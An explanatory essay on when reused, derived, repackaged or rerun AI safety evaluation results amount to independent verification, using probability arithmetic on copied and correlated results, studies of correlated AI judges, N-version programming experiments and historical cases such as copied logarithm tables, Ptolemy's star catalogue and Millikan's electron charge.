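# Whether reused, derived or repackaged AI safety evaluations count as independent verification

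## What does it mean to reuse, derive or repackage a safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Developers run these tests before release and publish the results in a system card, the document that describes a model's evaluations and safeguards. Afterwards, the developer may cite the results again for its next model, a ratings organisation may add them to an index, an outside laboratory may repeat the test, or an auditor may read the files. Each of them publishes a document that reports a safety result, but the document may contain a lot of new evidence or none.

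Independent verification means checking a claim using people, methods and evidence that would not fail for the same reasons as the original evaluation. This is stricter than everyday use, where "independent" often means only that someone other than the developer signed the report.

Writers use "evaluation" in different ways, some for a set of test questions and others for any activity that measures something about a model or its maker. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from the US standards institute, also describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". When discussing reuse, it is most convenient to treat an evaluation as a test of a named model version under stated conditions, together with the scoring and the conclusion drawn from it.

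### The parts of an evaluation

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to know whether its new Model A could help somebody make a biological weapon. It writes 200 tasks, and Model A succeeds at 60 of them, or 30%. The developer had already set its danger threshold at 50%, so it reports Model A as below the threshold.

To produce that report, the developer had to settle several things, including the claim (Model A cannot give dangerous help with biology), the exact version of Model A, with its safeguards on or off, and the test items, here the 200 tasks. It also had to settle the harness, the software that presents the tasks, gives the model its tools and records its answers. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides this software into two parts. An evaluation harness runs the whole test and adds up the grades, while an agent harness lets the model act by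 passing its requests to tools and returning the results. Anyone who tests an "agent" is therefore testing a model and an agent harness together.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and tuning used to bring out a model's full ability. It matters in tests for dangerous capabilities because a badly prompted model can look harmless. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns evaluators to tune their prompts on different items from the ones they report. It ranks failure to do so among the most common and consequential elicitation mistakes. It also warns that two companies hosting the same model may serve it with materially different capabilities, so even the label "Model A" may not specify exactly what was tested.

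The grader, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model, then decides whether each attempt succeeded. The raw records are the full transcripts of the attempts and the grader's logs. The score summarizes these records as a number. The last part is the interpretation, in this case the conclusion that 30% is below the danger threshold.

Any of these parts can be wrong. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, which found tasks that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the grading tests relied on a particular location. A model could do the work and still fail. In another case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better solution. Both faults lower the score, which is unfair to the model on a leaderboard but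 worse in a test for dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring.

Whoever produces a later document can create each part of the evaluation or reuse an existing one. An outside laboratory might write new biology tasks but use the developer's harness, or use the developer's tasks but build its own harness. Such reuse is normal practice. In its guidance for third-party evaluators who use pre-existing tests, the Network asks them to document what each test claims to measure and, where possible, to inspect the items by hand.

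### Kinds of reuse

Five terms cover most of what happens to an evaluation after its first publication.

- A reused result is an earlier result that somebody cites again, unchanged, in support of a new claim or document. A company that builds a tutoring app on Model A and quotes the 30% in its own safety statement is reusing a result.
- A derived result is a new figure that somebody gets by rescoring, recombining or adapting an earlier evaluation. Anthropic's guide gives the arithmetic for a model that succeeds on 75% of single attempts: the chance that it succeeds three times out of three is 0.75³, about 42%. The chance that it succeeds at least once in three is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. An analyst can publish any of the three figures from the same records without running the model again.
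- A repackaged result is an earlier result or test set under a new name, author or index. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, a system for tracing published scores to their origins, give the example of Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a composite that combines scores from six separately maintained benchmarks.
- A carried-over result is a result obtained on one model and used as evidence about another. A developer that releases Model B and points to Model A's 30% is carrying a result over.
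- A rerun is a fresh execution of an existing test, by the same party or another. It yields new raw records and a new score, even if every other part is borrowed.

These categories overlap. An index that averages Model A's biology score with its scores on other tests has both repackaged the result and derived a new one. People most easily confuse a derived result with a rerun, because both produce a "new" number. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) is unusually careful to distinguish them. It claims an independent reprocessing of raw files that the original study released, and expressly does not claim a fresh rerun of the 600 model calls behind them, which it describes as a stronger and separate experiment.

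None of this is misconduct. Evaluations take time and money, and *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that teams should be able to reuse evaluation infrastructure and the evidence that its controls work, adding checks only for what differs in their own setting. It does not settle which findings can be reused or under what conditions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about findings on the AI system itself. It says that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions in the verification record, never to a model family or brand, and that an updated model needs a new review.

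### Who ran the test, and what could it have caught?

The phrase "independently verified" tends to combine three questions: who ran the test, whether anyone ran anything new, and whether the new work could have exposed an error in the original work.

The standard terms for who ran a test come from product certification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard, classes an assessment as first-party when the organisation that provides the product carries it out. It is second-party when the assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a purchaser does, and third-party when the assessor is independent of the provider and has no such interest. An outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still counts as first-party. Writing on AI does not always use the terms this way. *FLARE-AI* (2026), for instance, uses "second-party" for evaluation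 under contract, which would include the work of any laboratory that a developer hires. Under the ISO definitions, that laboratory is a first party or a third party, depending on whether the developer controls its work. In what follows, the first party is the model's developer and a third party is an assessor with no stake in the model.

The distinction matters because developers have an interest in the answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which companies have inside access but lack the credibility of an assessor without a conflict of interest, while outside assessors may have that credibility but often lack the access. Self-assessment is still the default in many rulebooks. Of the 136 provisions on general-purpose AI in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 90 provide for self-assessment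 and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, and some do both.

The ISO standard defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, so two independent organisations may still use the same tasks and software. A laboratory with no ties to the developer can run a test it borrowed unchanged, while a second team inside the company, with new tasks and a new grader, may catch a mistake that the outside laboratory would have repeated.

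In a joint testing exercise among governments, Kenya contributed new fraud and phishing tasks but did not lead a strand of the testing or set the scoring, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The tests ran on the lead participant's platform, and the paper found no record of Kenya running tests itself. The exercise therefore combined Kenya's new test items with somebody else's harness and scoring. The paper treats independence as a property of such arrangements rather than of evaluators alone, which seems right. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading evidence about AI agents, gives credit for how strongly somebody checked a rating and separately records what type of party did the checking.

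The hardest of the three questions is whether the new work could have exposed an old error, because the answer depends on the error. For any particular error, we can suppose that one part of the evaluation was wrong and ask whether the later work would then have come out differently. A rerun will probably show if Model A scored poorly by chance, but it will repeat a grader's fault if the laboratory used the same grader. Errors that two evaluations share because they share a component are called common-cause errors.

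Good practice can also make an evaluation depend on the developer's results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check early on that their results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores, and to investigate large gaps. This is a sensible way to notice a badly served model, but it means that evaluators will look for faults in their own setup when their results disagree with the developer's and may stop looking when they agree.

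### Checking a figure, a method or a conclusion

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, distinguishes several kinds of outside assessment by what the assessor examines.

In replication testing, the assessor reruns the developer's test to see whether it produces the same figure. This may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, which the Forum concedes are often hard to get. A developer can also promise outside testing without promising replication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a rating of developers' safety policies, gave OpenAI 25% on this criterion because the company committed to working with third parties when it deemed that necessary, but not to having any evaluation replicated.

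In a methodology review, an assessor checks the design of an evaluation without running it. For example, the assessor might ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. This kind of review will miss bugs that appear only when the test runs.

In what the Forum calls holistic review, the assessor checks the safety conclusion by following the reasoning from the test results to the decision to release. The assessor looks for faults such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The documents the assessor reads describe how the developer meant its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they actually work.

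In all of these, the assessor works within the developer's framework. The Forum lists separately, under "robustness", assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods, and says that agreement between independent parties using different methods strengthens confidence.

Confirming a claim at one level does not confirm the claim at the next. An assessor can confirm that Model A scored 30% even if the 200 tasks measure the wrong thing, and the tasks can be excellent even if a 50% threshold is reckless. The ISO standard makes a related distinction between verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, and validation, which confirms that a claim is plausible for an intended future use. "Model A scored 30%" is a claim to verify, while "Model A is safe to release" looks more like a claim to validate.

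### Four documents about Model A

Back to the invented case. In the months after the developer's report, four more documents appear.

| Document | What is new in it | What comes from the developer's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model B's system card, which cites Model A's result | The claim about Model B | Everything else, all of it from tests on Model A |
| 2. A safety index, which includes Model A's score | The index's name and presentation | The score and everything behind it |
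| 3. An outside laboratory's rerun | The run, its raw records and its score | The tasks, the harness with its grader, and the threshold |
| 4. An auditor's report | The auditor's reading of the developer's records | The run, the records and the score |

Now suppose the grader wrongly rejected correct answers in unexpected formats, so 50 of Model A's 140 failures were really successes. The true count is 110 successes out of 200, or 55%, which puts Model A above the danger threshold.

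The developer repeats the 30% figure in Model B's system card, and the publisher of the index copies it. The outside laboratory reruns all 200 tasks and gets close to 30%, because the harness it reused includes the faulty grader. The auditor finds 60 passes in the records and confirms that the published figure matches them. Only an auditor who read the transcripts of the failed attempts and was willing to overrule the grader would have noticed the error.

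If the grader had worked but an employee had typed 60 where the records showed 110, the laboratory and the auditor would both have caught the mistake, but it would still have appeared in the card and the index.

Few evaluation results are reported by more than one party, and when they are, the scores often differ. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. Some of these differences are due to different settings or to sampling variation, which the 5% threshold ignores. Safety benchmarks rely on developers' reports alone in only 0.8% of cases, less than most other benchmarks. However, the "third-party" label in these data records who ran the evaluation, as the reporters themselves described it, not whose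 tasks and grader they used.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that researchers should treat every unchallenged safety claim as a potential single point of failure. Model A's score does not look unchallenged, because a regulator reading the four later documents could easily count them as four confirmations of it. But all four may rest on a single test with one faulty grader.

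## How much does a second result add if it depends on the first?

In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. He compares this to someone who is unsure when a train leaves and checks his memory by picturing the timetable. The picture can't confirm the time he remembers unless he can test the picture itself. Extra copies of the paper can't confirm a report either, because any mistake the reporter made will be in every copy.

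A regulator with two safety reports on the same model often can't tell how much of the second came from the first, and the second may contain some new work. Probability theory offers a way to calculate how much evidence the second report adds.

### Copied results

Suppose a safe model passes a test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe model passes it with probability 0.3. A pass is then three times as likely if the model is safe, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9/0.3 = 3. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds that the model is safe by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. If the odds start at 1 to 1, one pass raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A pass on a second, independent test with the same pass rates raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%. "Independent" here means that once we know whether the model is safe, knowing the first result doesn't help us predict the second.

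If the second report copies the first, it will show a pass whether or not the model is safe, so its likelihood ratio is 1/1 and the probability stays at 75%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the second report is a copy of the first. A copy repeats the first report's pass, while a real test passes a safe model 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. The second report therefore shows a pass with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if the model is safe and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it is unsafe. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.65, or about 1.46, which raises the odds that the model is safe from 3 to about 4.4, and the probability from 75% to about 81%.

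In general, let *a* be the probability that a safe model passes, *b* the probability that an unsafe one does, and *c* the chance that the second report copies the first. After one pass, the likelihood ratio of a second is

[c + (1 − c)a] / [c + (1 − c)b].

With *c* = 0 this is the full ratio *a*/*b*, and with *c* = 1 it is 1.

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Likelihood ratio of the second pass | Probability that the model is safe |
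|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 90% |
| 25% | 1.95 | 85% |
| 50% | 1.46 | 81% |
| 75% | 1.18 | 78% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 75% |

The ratio falls fastest as the chance of copying first rises from zero. At a 25% chance, the second report's ratio exceeds 1 by only about half as much as it would without copying. This happens because an unsafe model rarely passes a real test, so even a modest chance of copying becomes a good explanation for a second reported pass.

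If the first report shows a pass and the second shows a failure, the second must come from a real test, because a faithful copy of a pass can't show a failure. The failure therefore has its full likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, whatever *c* was, and the probability that the model is safe drops from 75% to 30%. An auditor should therefore discount a possibly dependent report only when it agrees with the first.

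When reports may be copies, additional passes can lower the probability that a model is safe. Suppose four more documents report a pass, as four did after the evaluation of the invented Model A, and there is an even chance that all four are copies or that all four are independent tests. A reader who counts them as independent gets odds of 243 to 1 that the model is safe, or 99.6%. The correct probability is about 83%, and it falls to about 80% with ten more passes instead of four. Even a safe model would pass ten independent tests in a row only 35% of the time, so an unbroken record begins to suggest copying.

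### Shared errors

Two reviewers can also do all their own work and still make the same mistake, for instance because both use the same faulty grader. The correlation *r* measures how much their mistakes overlap. If *r* is 0, one reviewer missing a fault makes the other no more or less likely to miss it, and if *r* is 1, they miss exactly the same faults.

If each reviewer misses a fault with probability *p*, then

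P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that both reviewers miss a fault if they are independent, and the second is the covariance, the extra chance that they miss it together. (If the reviewers miss at different rates *p* and *q*, the formula becomes pq + r√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)].) If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, the chance that both miss one is 4% if they are independent, 12% if *r* is 0.5 and 20% if *r* is 1, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing.

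When two reviewers tend to miss the same faults, the chance that both miss a fault rises proportionally more if the reviewers are good. At a correlation of *r* = 0.5, two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults will both miss a fault three times as often as they would if their misses were independent. If each misses only 2%, both will miss a fault about 25 times as often.

The same correlation gives an "effective number" of independent results. The average of *n* independent results, each wrong with probability *p*, has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If every pair has correlation *r*, the variance rises to p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. We can then ask how many independent results would have given that larger variance, and the answer is

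effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

At *r* = 0.5, two results are worth 1.33 independent results, and ten are worth 1.82. The total never reaches 1/*r*, which is 2, however many results are added.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies a related model from reliability engineering, common-cause failure, to audits of AI agents. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared component makes every reviewer miss a fault, and that otherwise each reviewer misses it independently with probability 20%. One reviewer misses the fault 28% of the time, two both miss it 13.6% of the time, and five all miss it just over 10% of the time. Adding more reviewers cannot bring the rate below 10%. If the second reviewer instead shares nothing with the first, and still misses 28% of faults, both miss the fault only 7.8% of the time, so adding one unrelated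 reviewer helps more than adding any number of related ones. That result depends on the figures chosen. If the shared component failed only 2% of the time, a large panel of related reviewers would do better than the unrelated pair.

### Nine AI judges

Researchers often use AI models to grade other models' answers, and some use panels of models from several companies in the hope that the judges' mistakes will cancel out. In the May 2026 preprint *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli measured how well this works with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

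The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Two more sets of sentence pairs gave 2.35 and 2.48. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine judges were equivalent to 9/4.52, or 1.99, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.391 a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges.

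On the main test, the nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In Kohli's simulation, the majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges on the panel agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges who all agreed.

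Picking judges from different companies made little difference. Two judges from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than two from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. People also share errors, but less than the judges did. Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

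All of these tasks have a short list of possible answers, and Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for open-ended work such as code review. Where people disagree about a sentence pair, the majority label may reflect a preference more than a correct answer. The confidence interval accounts for the choice of sentences but not the choice of judges. Developers have also since replaced several of these models.

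Newer models still seem to make many of the same errors as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.41 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, close to the 7.4 that the formula for two reviewers gives at an error rate of 8%. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human judgements about safety and helpfulness, the correlation was 0.60.

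Hossain and colleagues also show how dependence can change a conclusion. They used ten judges, made from five smaller open models with two prompts each, to test whether one set of answers was better than another. In one category of questions, the difference was statistically significant in 79% of their samples when they counted every vote as independent evidence, but in 52% when they counted each question once. In two other categories, the choice of method almost never changed whether the difference was significant.

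The effective number does not measure accuracy. Adding the five open models to a group of six frontier models, including the three above, raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83, because the weaker models made different mistakes. But the majority vote of all 11 judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three above, whose effective number was only 1.41. An accurate evaluation can be better than several less accurate ones that are more independent.

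These formulas are also hard to apply to safety evaluations in practice. Both studies could calculate *r* only because they had trusted answers to compare the judges with. Nobody has an answer key for whether a new model is safe to release, so an auditor will usually have to estimate the correlation from what the evaluations have in common. That estimate may be too low, because judges from different companies in these studies shared many of their errors despite having no obvious component in common.

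### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Some engineers hoped this would let them build very reliable systems out of ordinary programs. The Airbus A310 already used a pair of separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

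Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working from the same specification, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They could consult reference books but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases in earlier work.

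The programs were individually reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of about 100 against a threshold of 2.33. A shared university did not explain the joint failures, since all of the common faults they had analysed involved versions from both universities.

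Influential supporters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected strongly to Knight and Leveson's experiment. The fullest record of their objections is Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes them at length but is one side's account. The critics said that the students had followed no proper development method, that 200 test cases were far too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for the programs to differ. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) says the method requires separate teams under rules of isolation, with set channels of communication and explicit requirements for diversity. In his group's own experiment with six versions, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

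Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA experiment had counted faults in the code and never tested whether the versions failed on the same inputs. The reply is strong because voting fails whenever a majority of versions fail together, whatever the reason. In their own programs, faults in unrelated parts of the code had often caused failures on the same input. They also said that UCLA's 64-page specification had prescribed algorithms, which left its teams less freedom than Knight and Leveson's students had. Finally, they cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 versions from four universities. They say it reached the same conclusion as theirs, with a method close to UCLA's and one of their critics on the team.

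In 2005, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still called fault correlation a debatable topic. Lyu had been one of the original critics. The critics may well have been right that stricter methods reduce correlation, but Knight and Leveson could find no controlled experiment that had tested this. They concluded only that independence had failed for one program, so engineers should not assume it when calculating reliability. They did not claim that using several versions was useless.

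Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used the original specification, 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the screening. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models often failed on exactly the same inputs.

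Majority voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times. But more than half of the single-program average comes from one bad version that failed 10,469 times, and voting is very good at removing one outlier. It reduced shared failures much less, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

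Hardware redundancy works well because parts wear out at different times, but a design mistake is there from the start and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. Two designers can make the same mistake without copying each other or even sharing a tool, because some problems are harder than others.

Eckhardt and Lee worked out the theory in 1985. Suppose that no program fails on 90% of inputs, while on the other 10% each program has a 50% chance of failing. The average program then fails on 5% of inputs. Two programs fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 2.5% of all inputs. That is ten times the 0.25% we would get by multiplying 5% by 5%, because all the failures fall on the hard inputs. This happens even though the programmers worked in isolation and, on any given input, one program's failure has no effect on the other's.

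The chance that two programs fail together is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty across inputs, so their failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to teams that use different methods. In their version, the covariance between how hard inputs are for one method and how hard they are for the other replaces the variance. It can be zero or negative if each method is strong where the other is weak. A second evaluator therefore has reason to choose a different method, since a different team using the same method may find the same things hard.

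The mistakes in the two programming experiments fit this account. Four of the 27 students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but can fail in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. Others, testing whether three points lay on a straight line, checked for an angle of zero or 180 degrees but not both. The AI agents' most common error was also geometrical. When asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

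A shared specification can also cause failures. Ron and colleagues found that Knight and Leveson's specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. This ambiguity accounts for some of the agents' failures, although the circle error was much more common. Knight and Leveson had thought their specification had not caused failures, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

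Safety evaluations have hard inputs too. Suppose a model shows a dangerous ability only after hours of work with the right tools. Two laboratories that write their own tasks, build their own harnesses and never speak to each other could both miss it if they chose short tests because long ones are expensive. Their agreement would be poor evidence about the ability itself, though good evidence about what the model does in short sessions.

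### What dependent work can still catch

A check that shares some parts with the original can still find errors in the parts that differ. Even an exact repeat can reveal a mistake made in only one of the runs.

Many real errors are of this kind. One of the students' programs failed 1,297 times in a million because it used the index *i* where it needed *j*. Another failed 607 times because it never assigned a value along one path through a function. A second programmer is unlikely to make the same slip in the same place, so comparing two programs would usually reveal it, even if both programmers had the same weak grasp of geometry. In an evaluation, recounting the records would catch a typing error like the one imagined for Model A, and an analyst who rewrites the scoring code may find a bug in the first version. A rerun can expose invented scores, because a developer can't make an honest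 rerun produce a made-up figure. Recounting the records protects less against fraud, since a dishonest developer could have invented the records too.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a published score is right, a 10% chance that somebody mistyped or invented it, and a 10% chance that a faulty grader produced it. A laboratory reruns the test, reusing almost everything, including the grader, and gets the same score. Ignoring chance variation, the matching score rules out a typing error or fraud, so the risk that the score is wrong falls from 20% to 10/90, or about 11%. A second rerun with the same grader would leave the risk at 11%. To lower it further, somebody would have to replace the grader or read the transcripts.

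## How have scientists treated copied or shared measurements?

That calculation assumes somebody knows that the laboratory used the same grader. Astronomers, physicists and doctors have often had to discover that several results came from one source, usually after a mistake had spread. Researchers in different fields arrived at much the same practice of tracing each result to its source and counting each source once. Where results share only some of their inputs, researchers state how strongly the errors are correlated.

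### A misprint from 1628

Before electronic calculators, people multiplied large numbers by adding their logarithms, which they looked up in printed tables. A buyer who doubted one table could check it against another, but this was little help if both publishers had copied the same older table. Charles Babbage's *Notice respecting some errors common to many tables of logarithms*, read to the Astronomical Society of London in March 1827, dealt with such copied errors.

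In *Mr. Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms*, a letter to the *Assurance Magazine*, Edward Sang traced one such mistake through two centuries of tables. To ten decimal places, the logarithm of 52,943 is 4.7238085468. Vlacq's ten-place table of 1628 misprints the last five digits, 85468, as 85868. Calculating the logarithm and rounding it to seven places gives 4.7238085, but rounding Vlacq's figure gives 4.7238086. Sang found the wrong last digit in the tables of Sherwin (1741), Taylor (1792), Callet (1795), Hutton (1804 and 1838), Babbage (1841) and Shortrede (1844). In John Newton's eight-place table of 1658, the logarithm ends in 59, as the rounded misprint does, instead of 55.

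A shared error is much better evidence of copying than a shared correct figure, because everyone who calculates properly gets the same figure. Suppose two people separately calculate 100,000 logarithms, and each gets the last digit wrong in one entry per 1,000, equally often one too high or one too low. The chance that both make the same mistake at a given entry is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2, or one in two million, so we would expect about 0.05 shared mistakes in the whole table. If one had copied the other, we would expect about 100.

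Babbage is on Sang's list even though he had himself warned about errors shared between tables, and the way he made his table may explain why. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Table of the logarithms of the natural numbers from 1 to 108000*, a catalogue entry for a proof copy, he compared many existing tables and recalculated the entries where they differed. This is a good way to find an error in one table, but it would miss a wrong digit that appeared in all of them. Roegel, who has reconstructed Babbage's table, adds that Babbage copied the section above 100,000 from Callet, who took little care over last digits, and that this section contains many last-digit errors.

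Sang's own table had the mistake too. He had offered a free copy to anyone who found an error in it, and a reader in Milwaukee wrote in about the entry for 52,943. Sang replied that he had made his own calculations only for numbers above 100,000, so the error was Vlacq's. That was a fair defence, but it meant his table was original in one range and copied in another, and a buyer could not have told which was which from the figures. In 1874 he published a separate paper on the subject, *On Last-Place Errors in Vlacq's Table of Logarithms*.

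### Did Ptolemy copy Hipparchus?

A copy is harder to recognise if the copyist has adjusted the figures. In the second century CE, Claudius Ptolemy published a catalogue of about a thousand stars and presented their positions as his own observations. Critics have long accused him of taking most of the positions from the Greek astronomer Hipparchus, who had worked more than 250 years earlier, and adding 2 degrees 40 minutes to each longitude.

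To reuse Hipparchus's longitudes, Ptolemy would have had to adjust them for precession, a slow wobble of the Earth's axis that increases the longitude of every star by about 1° every 72 years. He believed the rate was 1° per century. Hipparchus was observing in about 129 BCE, and Ptolemy's catalogue is dated 137 CE, 265 years later. Over that period, Ptolemy's rate gives a shift of 2.65°, or almost exactly 2 degrees 40 minutes, but the true shift was nearly 3.7°. Ptolemy's longitudes are on average about 1° too small for his own time, which is what we would expect if he had updated old positions with the wrong rate.

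Ptolemy's defenders have another explanation for the missing degree. To measure a star's longitude, an observer had to start from the longitude of the Sun, and Ptolemy took that from his theory of the Sun's motion. The theory used Hipparchus's length for the year, which is about six minutes too long. Over 265 years this error adds up to more than a day, in which the Sun moves about 1°. Ptolemy could therefore have measured every star honestly and still got longitudes about 1° too small.

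If the defence is right, Ptolemy's catalogue still depends on Hipparchus, but only through the length of the year. Both accounts predict the same average error, so the errors in individual stars are better evidence of which is true. Adding the same amount to every longitude preserves each star's own error, while observing the stars again produces new ones. Historians needed Hipparchus's figures to compare the errors, but his catalogue was lost.

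Part of Hipparchus's lost star catalog may have been found in 2022. Science News' *Part of a lost, ancient star catalog has now been found* describes how Peter Williams, a biblical scholar at Cambridge, noticed what looked like astronomical measurements under the main text of a manuscript. He and his colleagues used multispectral imaging, which measures the light a page reflects at different wavelengths to bring out traces of erased writing (CNRS, *Discovery of extracts from a lost astronomical catalogue*). They also used precession to date the star positions to 129 BCE (*Hipparchus's map of the stars may finally have been found*, 2022).

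Gysembergh, Williams and Zingg (2022) conclude in *New evidence for Hipparchus' Star Catalogue revealed by multispectral imaging* that Ptolemy's catalogue was not based solely on Hipparchus's data. They also find that Hipparchus's recovered star positions are consistent with an accuracy of within 1°, which would make him significantly more accurate than Ptolemy. A news report, *Lost ancient astronomical text discovered hidden in medieval manuscript* (2022), goes further, saying the fragments refute the idea that Ptolemy's catalogue is merely a "copy", because the observations of four constellations differ.

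The paper's wording is safer. Differences in four constellations are good evidence that Ptolemy had another source for those stars, possibly his own observations, but he could still have copied stars elsewhere in the sky. Hipparchus also used equatorial coordinates, which follow the Earth's equator, while Ptolemy's follow the Sun's path. A copyist would have had to convert the positions, which could have introduced small differences. As with Sang's table, the answer may differ from entry to entry.

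### The charge of the electron

Ptolemy's defenders blame his error on a shared input, and physicists measuring the charge of the electron had the same problem. In the 1910s, Robert Millikan measured the charge using tiny charged drops of oil. He calculated each drop's size from how fast it fell through air, then its charge from how it moved in an electric field. Air slows a falling drop, so he needed a figure for the viscosity of air, and the one he used was slightly too low.

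The calculated charge is proportional to the viscosity to the power 3/2, so a 1% error in the viscosity causes an error of about 1.5% in the charge. Millikan's charge came out less than 1% too low. He could not have found the error in the viscosity by measuring more drops, because he used the same value for all of them. Another laboratory that rebuilt his apparatus and looked up the same value could not have found it either.

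The error also affected other constants. Chemists knew the total charge of a mole of electrons from electrolysis, and physicists divided it by Millikan's value for the charge of one electron to get Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole. Since his value was too low, Avogadro's number came out too high. A reference table could list the two constants on separate lines without showing that both were wrong because of the same mistake.

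Physicists found the error around 1930 with a method that didn't involve air. They used X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in crystals, which gave them Avogadro's number and from it the charge of the electron. The result disagreed with Millikan's, but the disagreement alone didn't show which method was wrong. New measurements of the viscosity of air settled the question.

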